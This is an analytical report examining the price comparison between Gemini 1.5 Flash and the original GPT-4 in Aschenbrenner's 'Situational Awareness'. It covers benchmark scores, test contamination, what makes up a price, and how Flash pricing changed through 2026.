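# The price comparison between Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4 in "Situational Awareness"

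## The price comparison and the argument it serves

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on the future of AI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had fired him two months earlier, and he launched the essays alongside an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. By AGI he means a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer, and he calls its arrival by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He bases his case on extrapolating trends, and a price comparison is one of his smaller pieces of evidence. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, released in May 2024, cost 85 times less per unit of input text and 57 times less per unit of output text than OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost 14 months earlier. Aschenbrenner took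 this as a sign that the algorithms behind such models were improving fast.

Both products are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 as its best model. It later sold updated versions at other prices, so this report calls the March 2023 version "original GPT-4". Flash was a budget product. Demis Hassabis (2024), the head of Google DeepMind, presented it in *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents* as a lighter version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that was fast and cheap to serve at scale. Google made Flash by distillation, training the smaller model on the outputs of 1.5 Pro.

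Software developers use these models through a programming interface (API) and pay by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. The list price is the published price per million tokens, with a higher rate for output than for input. It covers inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. Training, the process that creates the model, is a separate expense, and this distinction matters a good deal for what the comparison can prove.

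### What Aschenbrenner wrote

The comparison is a single bullet point in the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. Aschenbrenner writes that Gemini 1.5 Flash performs between "GPT-3.75-level" and GPT-4 level, while "costing 85x/57x (input/output) less than the original GPT-4 (extraordinary gains!)".

That is a claim of rough likeness, and his note 16 gives the grounds for it. On LMSys, a public leaderboard for chatbots, Flash ranked above the original GPT-4 and below the updated versions. It performed about as well as the original on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and on GPQA, a set of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. On MMLU it did not keep up: the note puts Flash roughly in the middle between GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. (The note has number 16 on the essay's website and 15 in the PDF edition, Aschenbrenner's *Situational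 Awareness* (2024).)

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources. Aschenbrenner remarks that MMLU leans more towards knowledge than the reasoning tests do. The label "GPT-3.75" seems to express his MMLU finding as a version number, since 3.75 is halfway between 3.5 and 4.

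Aschenbrenner never claimed that Gemini 1.5 Flash matched GPT-4's MMLU score for a small fraction of the price, and his note contradicts it, but people often retell the comparison that way. The mistake may come from an earlier passage in the same chapter, where he calls MMLU basically solved because "models like GPT-4 and Gemini get ~90%". "Gemini" refers to a family of models, and the remark can't be about Flash if Flash sat midway between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

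### The arithmetic

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, lists prices of $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, or $30 and $60 per million. Aschenbrenner compares these with $0.35 and $1.05 per million for Flash.

| Price per million tokens | Original GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Ratio | Ratio per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $30 | $0.35 | 86 | 45 |
| Output | $60 | $1.05 | 57 | 32 |
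| Blended, 3 parts input to 1 part output | $37.50 | $0.525 | 71 | 39 |

The input ratio is 85.7, which "Situational Awareness" truncates to 85. The blended row gives one number in place of separate input and output figures. The last column converts each fall to a yearly rate by raising the ratio to the power 12/14, since the two releases were 14 months apart.

The prices came with conditions, but none of them weakens his comparison. Willison (2024) records in *llm-gemini 0.1a4*, a launch-day note, that the $0.35 rate covered prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and that longer ones cost $0.70. The lower rate is the right one to use because the original GPT-4 could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time. OpenAI also sold a 32,768-token version at double the price, which would make the ratios 171 and 114.

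Google first listed the output price of Gemini 1.5 Flash at $0.53 and changed it to $1.05 in late May, and its product lead Logan Kilpatrick called the first figure a typo, according to ITC.ua's *Google suddenly increased the cost of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 98%* (2024). At $0.53, the output ratio would have been 113. Aschenbrenner used the corrected price, which is less favorable to his argument. That price was also very recent, as Google opened paid billing in AI Studio, its platform for developers, only on 30 May, according to Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick's *Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash GA, 1.5 Flash tuning support* (2024).

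### The same prices on a mathematics test

Aschenbrenner also uses the two price lists in a chart of what it cost to score about 50% on MATH. He measures the fall in cost in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, and writes that inference efficiency on this test improved by "nearly 3 OOMs—1,000x—in less than two years".

His note 12 shows the calculation, which has two steps. The first compares the cost of running Minerva, a 2022 Google model, with that of GPT-4. Minerva scored 50.3% by majority vote, meaning that it answered each problem 64 times and the most common answer counted. Processing the prompt afresh for each attempt would multiply the cost by 64, but the prompt is always the same, so a system can process it once and reuse the result. Aschenbrenner supposes that output makes up a third of the cost of a single attempt. Then 64 attempts cost 2/3 + 64/3 = 22 times as much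 as one, which he writes as about 20. A "knowledgeable friend" told him that Minerva was also two to three times as expensive to run as GPT-4, and a quick check suggested that it used somewhat fewer tokens per answer. He settles on 20x for the whole step, which in effect leaves out the friend's factor.

The second step goes from GPT-4 to Flash. GPT-4 scored 42.5% on MATH before release and 52.9% in early 2023, and Flash scored 54.9%. Aschenbrenner reduces the price gap from 85x on input and 57x on output to 30x, because Flash might write longer solutions. List prices are per token, so the cost of solving a problem also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Based on output prices, the 30x figure would hold even if Flash used nearly twice as many tokens as GPT-4.

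Multiplying the steps gives 20 × 30 = 600, or 2.8 OOMs, which the main text rounds up to "nearly 3 OOMs". The headline figure of 1,000x is two thirds higher than 600x. But using the full blended ratio of 71 instead of 30 would have given about 1,400x, so 1,000x is within the range his own inputs produce.

The fall from GPT-4 to Flash is better supported than the fall from Minerva to GPT-4. It comes from published prices, with a discount, while the earlier fall comes from an assumed split of costs and an acquaintance's guess. Some of the earlier fall may also have little to do with better algorithms, since a model that gets a problem right in one attempt instead of 64 may have been trained with more computation. Unlike the bullet point, the chart holds performance roughly fixed, showing what one particular score cost at different dates.

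### What the comparison is evidence for

Aschenbrenner forecasts by "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude). He starts with the computation used to train the leading models, which had been growing by about 0.5 OOM a year. To this he adds algorithmic progress, meaning the fall in the computation needed to reach a given performance, excluding gains from cheaper or faster hardware. If a better method reaches the same result with a tenth of the computation, he counts that as a tenfold gain in "effective compute". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts this accounting, citing him, and estimates that effective compute grows about 10x a year. He treats "unhobbling" separately and gives no firm number for it. This is his word for gains from things like tools and step-by-step reasoning that bring out abilities a model already has.

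He forecasts algorithmic progress of 0.5 OOM a year, or about 3x. Over the four years after GPT-4, that comes to 2 OOMs, with a range of 1 to 3 by the end of 2027. Including growth in physical computation, his best guess is a total gain of about 5 OOMs, which he thinks would produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The rate of 0.5 comes from research on how much computation it takes to train a model to a given standard, not from prices. The research covers image recognition from 2012 to 2021 and, with wider error bars, language models from 2012 to 2023. This evidence is scarcer for recent years, which matter most, because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. Prices were still public, so Aschenbrenner used them for those years.

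"Situational Awareness" makes three observations about price. GPT-4 launched at about the same price as GPT-3 had, despite being far better. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in the spring of 2024, cut the price of GPT-4-level models by a factor of 6 for input and 4 for output. The third observation compares the price of Gemini 1.5 Flash with that of GPT-4.

He tries to turn a price into a quantity of algorithmic progress only for GPT-3 and GPT-4. He uses the Chinchilla scaling laws, a published rule for dividing training computation between a larger model and more data. Under that rule, model size grows by half as many OOMs as effective compute does, and the cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its size. So 2 OOMs of effective compute should have made GPT-4 about ten times as expensive to run as GPT-3. The price hardly changed, and he infers that better algorithms cancelled the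 increase, which would make them responsible for around half of the gain in effective compute. He calls the calculation "very naive" and says that it is wrong in various ways. He doesn't convert the 85x/57x figure for Flash into a rate of algorithmic progress, and uses it only as a sign that progress is fast and has not slowed down.

The strongest point in Aschenbrenner's favour is that his forecast needs algorithms to account for less than a third of the price fall, measured in OOMs. At 0.5 OOM a year, 14 months of algorithmic progress would cut costs by a factor of 3.8 (0.58 OOM), while the blended price fell by a factor of 71 (1.85 OOMs). The forecast still stands if the rest came from better chips, thinner profit margins and Flash being a somewhat weaker model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) later tried to separate these causes. It estimated that the price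 of a fixed benchmark result fell 5x to 10x a year and that algorithms accounted for about 3x a year, which is close to his rate. But the comparison is a weak test of the forecast, because a 71x fall is also compatible with an algorithmic rate several times higher than his, or somewhat lower.

Another problem is that Aschenbrenner is forecasting the efficiency of training, while prices reflect the cost of inference. He concedes in note 13 that gains in inference need not be gains in training, and that some will come from tricks that only help with running a model. He gives two reasons for counting them anyway. First, price drops this large suggest that a great deal of algorithmic progress is possible and is happening. Second, the same improvement often helps with both training and inference. For example, if it lets a smaller model do the work of a larger one, the smaller model has fewer parameters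 (the adjustable numbers inside it) and so needs less arithmetic for each token in both.

The second reason is sound in general, but Flash is an awkward example of it. Google had to train 1.5 Pro before distilling Flash from it, so Flash's small size is weaker evidence of the total cost of reaching that level of ability.

In the next chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, this difficulty mostly goes away. Aschenbrenner argues that once AI systems can do AI research, companies will run millions of copies of them, and the cost of inference will determine how many copies and experiments they can afford. He also states the numbers more loosely, calling Flash "near-100x cheaper than GPT-4" and turning the 600x on MATH into "near-1000x cheaper inference". He adds that Flash ran about ten times as fast as the original GPT-4 with similar results on reasoning tests. He reasons that if a few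 hundred people could find such a speed-up in a year, automated researchers would soon find more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the same feedback loop and also treats inference efficiency as the relevant quantity, but it uses a pooled estimate of about 2.5x a year, whereas the raw prices of Flash and GPT-4 would suggest roughly 40x.

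## Whether the two models had the same capability

By most available scores, Gemini 1.5 Flash was about as good as the original GPT-4 at competition mathematics and science questions, and people slightly preferred its answers in conversation. It was clearly worse on MMLU. It also did worse on school arithmetic, so the usual summary, that Flash matched GPT-4 on reasoning and trailed only on knowledge, is not quite accurate.

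Most of these comparisons combine scores from different testers. GPT-4's MMLU score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and Flash's comes from a product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Models*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has collected scores for both models in one table. The best controlled evidence comes from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, in which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) gave both models the same prompts on a new set of problems called GSM1k.

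| Test | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.0% | 78.9% | 86.4% | OpenAI; Google DeepMind |
| MATH | – | 54.9% | 42.5%, later 52.9% | Situational Awareness; Google DeepMind |
| MATH, hardest level only | – | 23% | 23% (June 2023 version) | Epoch AI |
| GPQA Diamond | – | 39% | 33% | Epoch AI |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 1,106 (Turbo version) | 1,227 | 1,186 | Epoch AI |
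| GSM1k | 75.0% (Turbo version) | 83.5% | 92.3% | Zhang and colleagues |

### The gap on MMLU

Flash scored 8.9 points above GPT-3.5 on MMLU and 7.5 points below GPT-4. That is 54% of the way from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so Aschenbrenner's description of it as roughly in the middle is accurate. But Flash made 55% more mistakes than GPT-4. It got 21.1% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 13.6% wrong, a difference of about 1,050 questions over the whole test.

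Companies don't all run MMLU the same way, so part of the gap could come from method. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, reran the test on 25 models with simple, standardized prompts, using Stanford's open evaluation framework. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 82.4%, 4 points below the figure OpenAI had reported for an internal version that outsiders can't use. Flash was not included because it came out two weeks after they published. Other models' scores ranged from 5.0 points below the reported figures to 1.8 points above, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 1.8 points lower. If Flash also scored 1.8 points lower, its gap with GPT-4 would shrink from 7.5 points to 5.3. Even with the largest upward change, Flash would reach only 80.7%, below GPT-4's 82.4%.

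Google seems to have tested Flash in the ordinary way, with a few example questions in the prompt. The same product page lists Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the top model of Google's previous generation, at 83.7%. That is the score Mai and Liang give for the ordinary method, while Google had advertised 90.04% for Ultra using a more elaborate one. (The 90.04% probably explains Aschenbrenner's remark about Gemini getting about 90%.)

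### The other tests

Flash scores higher than GPT-4 on MATH, but the size of its lead depends on which GPT-4 score one uses. The pre-release score of 42.5% looks too low to be a fair baseline, because Epoch AI lists GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker and much cheaper model, at 44% on a 500-problem version of the same test. Flash leads GPT-4's later score of 52.9% by 2 points, and the two models are level on the hardest problems, so MATH is best treated as a tie.

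On GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the PhD-level science questions, Flash leads by 6 points. That's about 12 questions, and random guessing would score 25%. So this is weak evidence that Flash was better than GPT-4 and somewhat stronger evidence that it wasn't much worse.

In the Chatbot Arena (the LMSys leaderboard), people read two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one. Flash's 41-point lead over the original GPT-4 implies that it would win about 56% of their matches. But a much weaker model can also do well in the Arena. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, has a rating of 1,152, which implies a 45% win rate against GPT-4. On MMLU, Mai and Liang put the 8B model at 66.8%, more than 15 points below GPT-4. Most people's questions evidently don't require much of the knowledge that separates these models, and voters may also reward a pleasant style.

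However, Flash made about twice as many errors as GPT-4 on GSM1k, a test of school arithmetic. Its score was halfway between those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, much as it was on MMLU. Flash did worse with a second style of prompt, scoring 80.8% against GPT-4's 92.7%.

There are two reasons to discount this result somewhat. Zhang and colleagues used software that marks a correct answer as wrong if its format doesn't follow the examples, and Google's models may have lost more points this way. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, dropped from 89.0% to 81.6% when the prompt changed, probably not because its arithmetic got worse. The researchers also list their GPT-4 only as "gpt-4" and ran it between April and July 2024, so it may have been an updated version. Still, for the two models to be level, formatting would have to explain a gap of 9 points under one prompt and 12 under the other, which seems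 unlikely.

### Why a small model can keep up on reasoning and lag on knowledge

A language model stores knowledge in its parameters, and a smaller model has fewer of them. This matters a lot on MMLU, where each question may need a separate fact about law, medicine or history, and one fact seldom helps answer another question.

A method for solving equations works on thousands of problems, so it is more useful for the space it takes up in a model than a single fact. A small model can also spend more computation on a hard question by working through it in written steps. But writing out steps won't help it recall a court case it never stored.

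Distillation probably increases the difference. Hassabis describes it as transferring the "most essential knowledge and skills" from the larger model to the smaller one, so some less essential knowledge is presumably not transferred. The uses he recommends for Flash include summarizing text and extracting data from long documents, two tasks in which the user supplies the facts.

This account relies on an assumption about size. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, and Aschenbrenner himself calls Flash only "presumably smaller" than Gemini 1.5 Pro. But Google's own scores show the same pattern between Flash and the older Gemini 1.0 Ultra:

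| Test | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 83.7% | 78.9% |
| MATH | 53.2% | 54.9% |
| GPQA, main set | 35.7% | 39.5% |
| Big-Bench Hard (multi-step reasoning) | 83.6% | 85.5% |
| Natural2Code (programming) | 74.9% | 77.2% |

One company reported every score here, so differences in method are less of a worry than in the comparison with GPT-4. Flash is slightly ahead on everything except MMLU, where it's almost 5 points behind. The programming result is especially useful because Google DeepMind kept those questions off the web, so Flash is unlikely to have memorized them.

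For a developer in 2024, Flash was a reasonable substitute for the original GPT-4 for working through a problem or a supplied document, but a worse substitute when the model had to answer from memory.

### When a much cheaper model first matched GPT-4 on MMLU

In May 2024, no model matched GPT-4's MMLU score at an 85th of its price. Epoch AI lists two models released that month that reached GPT-4's 86% (it rounds to whole numbers). GPT-4o, at a blended price of $7.50, was 5 times cheaper than the original GPT-4. Gemini 1.5 Pro, at $2.19, was 17 times cheaper, but that price appears to be a later one, because the same table lists the May 2024 version of Flash at $0.13, a quarter of its launch price. The saving for the same score was therefore between 5x and 17x at the time.

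A model is at least 85 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 if it costs $0.44 or less on the blended measure. The first such model in Epoch AI's table to reach 86% is Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google released on 5 February 2025. It scored 88% and cost $0.18, making it more than 200 times cheaper than GPT-4. Some models from 2024 were cheap enough but scored below 86%, including GPT-4o mini at $0.26 and Microsoft's Phi-4 at $0.12.

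DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, is a strong candidate for an earlier date. LLM Reference's *Benchmark Leaderboard*, which gathers scores from other sites, lists its score as 88.5%. At Epoch AI's price of $0.48, it was 78 times cheaper than GPT-4, which is less than 85x but more than Flash's own blended discount of 71x. Qwen2.5-72B, another open-weight model, came out in September 2024 and might move the date earlier still. LLM Reference lists its score as 88.2%, but published scores differ by about three points, and the lower ones are below GPT-4's.

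Excluding Qwen, no model matched GPT-4's MMLU score at a discount like Flash's until 21 to 23 months after GPT-4's release. People who credit Flash with this are seven to nine months too early.

### How contamination affects the comparison

A model can score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The main worry is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. MMLU is vulnerable to this because its questions came from the web.

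OpenAI checked whether MMLU questions had leaked into GPT-4's training data by searching the data for short strings of characters from each of 1,000 questions. It estimated that about 0.6% of the test had leaked. Even if GPT-4 got all of those questions right only because of the leak, this would have raised its score by at most 0.6 points, which is small next to the 7.5-point gap between the two models. But the search can miss a question that appears in slightly different words, so the true share may be higher.

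Other models have had similar leaks. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found an MMLU question almost word for word, along with its answer, in the training data of Meta's Llama models. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), a collection of reported cases, lists MMLU among the tests that had leaked to GPT-3.5. This affects the claim that Flash was halfway to GPT-4, because if GPT-3.5's true score were 67% instead of 70%, Flash would have covered 61% of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not 54%. Concern about contamination led researchers to build a replacement test, *MMLU-CF* (2024), meant to be free of it.

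Leaked questions can raise a model's score without adding any skill. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained on copies of the MATH test problems. The advantage from this training disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, whatever the size of the model or the number of copies.

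What matters for comparing Flash with GPT-4 is the difference in inflation between them. If contamination added *f* points to Flash's MMLU score and *g* points to GPT-4's, then

true gap = 7.5 + *f* − *g*.

If test questions in the training data raised both models' MMLU scores equally, the gap remains 7.5 points. If they raised Flash's score more, the true gap was wider. This is more likely than the reverse, because most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, about a year after MMLU came out, and the questions had much longer to spread online before Google trained Flash. On MMLU, this would only strengthen the finding that Flash was behind. On MATH, it could change the conclusion. Flash leads the later GPT-4 score by 2 points, which is roughly a tie, and a little extra inflation would mean Flash was actually behind.

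GPT-4 also had some help on MATH, because OpenAI included problems from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, in its training data. These were not the test questions, so this isn't contamination in the strict sense. But training on the same kind of problem can raise a score by more than it raises general ability. OpenAI advises readers to treat the GSM8K result as between performance on a new task and performance after training for that specific test. The same caution seems right for GPT-4's MATH score, and perhaps for Flash's, since Google may have done something similar.

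Errors in MMLU's answer key also make the two models look more alike than they were. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the official answers are wrong and that both models gave the right answer to those questions but were marked wrong. Actual mistakes would then fall to 8.6% of the test for GPT-4 and 16.1% for Flash, so Flash would have made 87% more mistakes than GPT-4 rather than 55% more.

### Aschenbrenner's reply on contamination

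Aschenbrenner dismisses the problem in note 5 of Situational Awareness, on GPT-4's results on high school and college exams: "And no, these tests aren't in the training set". He argues that AI labs work hard to keep their tests clean because they need good measurements, and adds that a recent analysis by the data company Scale AI confirmed that the leading labs don't overfit to benchmarks.

The first claim is wrong if taken literally. OpenAI reported that 39% of the questions on the LSAT (the law school admission test) it gave GPT-4, and 73% of those on the AP US History exam, were in the model's training data. Aschenbrenner's broader point is better supported, because removing those questions made little difference to most results, and GPT-4's LSAT score rose from 163 to 169 without them.

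The Scale AI analysis is almost certainly the GSM1k study, because Zhang and colleagues worked at Scale AI and their findings match his description. They paid people to write 1,205 new arithmetic problems that closely resembled GSM8K, without help from language models. When other annotators tried to pick the one new problem out of a set of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

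A model that had memorized GSM8K should do worse on the new problems. Several did, by up to 8 points, but GPT-4's score rose from 91.1% on the old problems to 92.3% on the new ones, and Flash's rose from 79.7% to 83.5%. This is good evidence that leaked questions didn't inflate either model's score on school arithmetic.

It doesn't settle much about MMLU, though, because Zhang and colleagues consider two possible explanations for their result. The leading developers may have been more careful about contamination, which is Aschenbrenner's view, or their models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Among the models of the French company Mistral, only the largest showed no sign of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that Mistral kept the test out of only that model's training data.

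If they're right, clean results on arithmetic are only weak evidence that leaked questions didn't affect a test of knowledge. A capable model can work out the answer to a new arithmetic problem, but it often can't work out a fact it never learned. A model could therefore pass the GSM1k check even if leaked questions had raised its MMLU score.

### MMLU in 2026

MMLU no longer separates strong models well. LLM Reference gives GPT-4o, from May 2024, and the much newer DeepSeek V4 Flash the same score of 88.7%, and the models in 12th to 16th place are within 0.2 points of each other. When scores are this close, small choices about scoring can change the ranking. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares nine ways of scoring the test, and GPT-4.1 ranks anywhere from 9th to 19th depending on the method. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had beaten GPT-4's score at less than a hundredth of the price, ranks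 between 20th and 26th.

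## What list prices show about the cost of running a model

The difference in price between Flash and GPT-4 wouldn't equal the difference in what they cost to run, even if Flash had matched GPT-4 on every test. A company can lower a price because its model needs less computation, because chips got cheaper or because a rival charges less. Google cut Flash's price by a factor of four within three months of launch, probably mostly because of competition. Google's own statements suggest that costs fell by around 4.6x a year, which is fast but far below the 39x a year that the list prices of GPT-4 and Flash imply.

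### The parts of a price

For a model sold by the token,

price = (computation per token × hardware cost per unit of computation) ÷ (share of capacity in use × (1 − profit margin)).

A chip costs nearly as much when idle as when busy, so the cost per token depends on the share of capacity in use. The profit margin here is the part of the price left after the cost of running the model, so it also has to pay for training and research.

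Algorithmic progress mainly reduces the computation needed per token. Better training methods let a smaller model do the same work, and a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Better software can keep chips busier, for example by processing many users' requests together. But algorithms don't change the price of a chip or a company's profit margin. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) attributes the fall in the price of GPT-4-level output, from $60 to under $1.50 by early 2025, to model design, better chips and a price war. It also argues that providers with spare capacity have sold below marginal cost.

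Because these parts multiply, moderate changes in each can produce a very large price ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Flash needed a tenth of GPT-4's computation per token and ran on hardware that cost half as much. Suppose also that 50% of its hardware capacity was in use, compared with 30% for GPT-4, and that its profit margin was 15%, compared with 60%. The price would then fall by a factor of 10 × 2 × 1.67 × 2.1, or about 71, which matches the actual blended ratio. Algorithms would have contributed a factor of 10 and everything else a factor of about 7.

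Lower profit margins can't explain the whole fall in price, though. If Google sold Flash at cost and the two models cost the same to run, OpenAI's margin on GPT-4 would have had to be 98.6%.

### The choice of baseline

The day before Flash came out, OpenAI announced GPT-4o at $5 for input and $15 for output, so it no longer needed to charge $30 and $60 for a model as good as GPT-4. Flash's input and output prices were each one-fourteenth of GPT-4o's. The blended ratio of 71 is therefore the product of a 5x fall in price from the original GPT-4 to GPT-4o and a 14x gap between GPT-4o and Flash.

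*Anthropic and Google's new mid-sized models are on par with GPT-4o* (Lee, 2024) describes the 5x part of the fall as a series of cuts. GPT-4 Turbo cost a third to a half as much as the original GPT-4, and GPT-4o cost half as much as Turbo. This part is easier to interpret because one company sold both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and GPT-4o was the better model.

A critic could say that the other 14x isn't progress, because it compares a premium product with a budget one at the same date. Gaps like that are normal. OpenAI's own budget model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, cost $0.50 per million input tokens at the time, as Willison noted, which was a tenth of GPT-4o's price.

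The reply is that measuring change over time requires an earlier price, and the original GPT-4 is the natural source. No budget model could do competition mathematics as well as GPT-4 in March 2023, but one could in May 2024. Comparing two models on sale in the same week would miss this shift of ability from the premium product to the budget one. This argument seems right for mathematics and science questions, though not for MMLU.

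The original GPT-4's price may have been well above its running cost, because the model had few serious rivals at launch and OpenAI had limited capacity to serve it. This makes the ratio between its price and Gemini 1.5 Flash's a less reliable measure of efficiency, but it doesn't affect a claim about what customers paid.

### The August 2024 price cut

Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more*, announced that from 12 August Flash would cost $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. That made it 400 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 on input and 200 times cheaper on output, or 286 times on the blended measure. (The 71% cut they give for output confirms that the earlier price was $1.05 and not $0.53.)

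This is a useful test because the product stayed the same while its blended price fell exactly fourfold, or 0.6 OOM, in 90 days. Aschenbrenner expects algorithmic progress of 0.5 OOM a year. If list prices directly measured algorithmic progress, the price cut would imply more than a year of progress in those 90 days.

Some of the cut could reflect real efficiency gains. Pichai (2024), Google's chief executive, told investors that October that the company had cut the cost of a query in AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, by more than 90% in 18 months. In Google's *Q4 earnings call*, he reported a 78% fall in the cost of serving Gemini over 2025. Both figures imply a fall of roughly 4.6x a year, or about 1.5x in three months. At that rate, efficiency would explain a factor of 1.5 in the fourfold cut, leaving a factor of 2.7 for other causes. This estimate is rough, since savings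 can come in jumps and engineers may find many of them soon after a launch.

Google seems to have set the new prices in response to a competitor. In July, OpenAI had released GPT-4o mini at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, half of what Flash then cost on the blended measure. Google's new prices were exactly half of GPT-4o mini's on both input and output. It would be a strange coincidence if Google's costs had led to exactly those prices. Willison (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop*, called the pricing war "red hot", and The Decoder's *Google cuts Gemini 1.5 Flash prices and adds new PDF features* also treats the cut as part of a price war. Flash's launch price, $0.525 on the blended measure, had also been close to the $0.50 price of Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic had released two months before Flash.

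It's less clear whether this weakens Aschenbrenner's argument. If the August price still covered Google's costs, Flash had been much cheaper to run in May than its launch price suggested, and the 85x/57x comparison overstated Flash's cost. If Google was selling at a loss, the 400x figure partly reflects a subsidy. I think the first is somewhat more likely, because Google later gave Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite the same prices, and companies don't usually repeat a loss-making promotion on a new product. But nobody outside OpenAI knows GPT-4's margin, so the true ratio of costs could still be above or below 85x.

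### The Flash line since 2024

The August 2024 price was the lowest Google has charged for a main Flash model. The table takes most of the later models' prices from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The price of Gemini 4 Hydrogen comes from TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), which describes the model as the successor to the Flash line.

| Model | Date | Input | Output | Blended | Times cheaper than original GPT-4 |
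|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.35 | $1.05 | $0.525 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, after the cut | August 2024 | $0.075 | $0.30 | $0.13 | 286 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.26 | 143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | $0.30 | $2.50 | $0.85 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | $0.50 | $3.00 | $1.13 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | $1.50 | $9.00 | $3.38 | 11 |
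| Gemini 3.6 Flash, introductory price | July 2026 | $0.75 | $3.75 | $1.50 | 25 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November 2026 | $1.50 | $7.50 | $3.00 | 12.5 |

Google Cloud's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash is higher than the $0.18 blended price that Epoch AI records. Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash have the same introductory price as 3.6, and all three move to $1.50 and $7.50 in January 2027.

The blended price has risen 23-fold since August 2024. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) still describes the newest model as fast and cost-efficient, but the model is only 12.5 times cheaper than the original GPT-4.

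A higher price for a newer Flash model doesn't make GPT-4's abilities more expensive, as long as a cheap model with those abilities stays on sale. "Flash" is the name Google gives to a series of models, each more capable than the last. The price of a fixed capability is the lowest price of any model that reaches it, whatever the model is called. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat both GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash on MMLU and cost less than 1.5 Flash had at launch. A developer who needed only that level of ability had no reason to pay for Gemini 3.5 Flash when it came out.

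Some of the increase may also be profit. Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, notes that OpenAI had doubled its price between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and that Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 1.46 times as much as its predecessor. He suspects all three companies were testing how much their customers would tolerate. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said demand was so strong that Google could not meet it.

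Google reported that the cost of serving Gemini fell by a factor of 4.5 in 2025. Over the same year, the price of its main Flash model rose by a factor of 4.3 between versions 2.0 and 3. The two figures don't cover the same models, and Google hasn't defined the "unit" in its unit costs. Still, someone judging Google's efficiency by Flash prices that year would have concluded that serving costs rose when they actually fell.

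### Price per token and price per task

Customers want finished tasks, and models differ a lot in how many tokens they use to complete one. The difference has grown with reasoning models, which write long "thinking" text before they answer. Companies bill this text as output, though the user may never see it.

In an example from *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved a lottery question from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Their written answers were about the same length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749.

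| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Answer tokens | 562 | 586 |
| Price per million output tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Cost of output | $0.014 | $0.037 |

Flash was nearly five times cheaper per token, used 12 times as many tokens and ended up costing 2.6 times as much. At the original GPT-4's output price, $0.037 would have bought 617 tokens, about the length of Flash's visible answer. In other words, the extra thinking used up the entire 20-fold fall in the output price since 2023. (The buyer does get something for it, since the original GPT-4 was much weaker at competition mathematics.)

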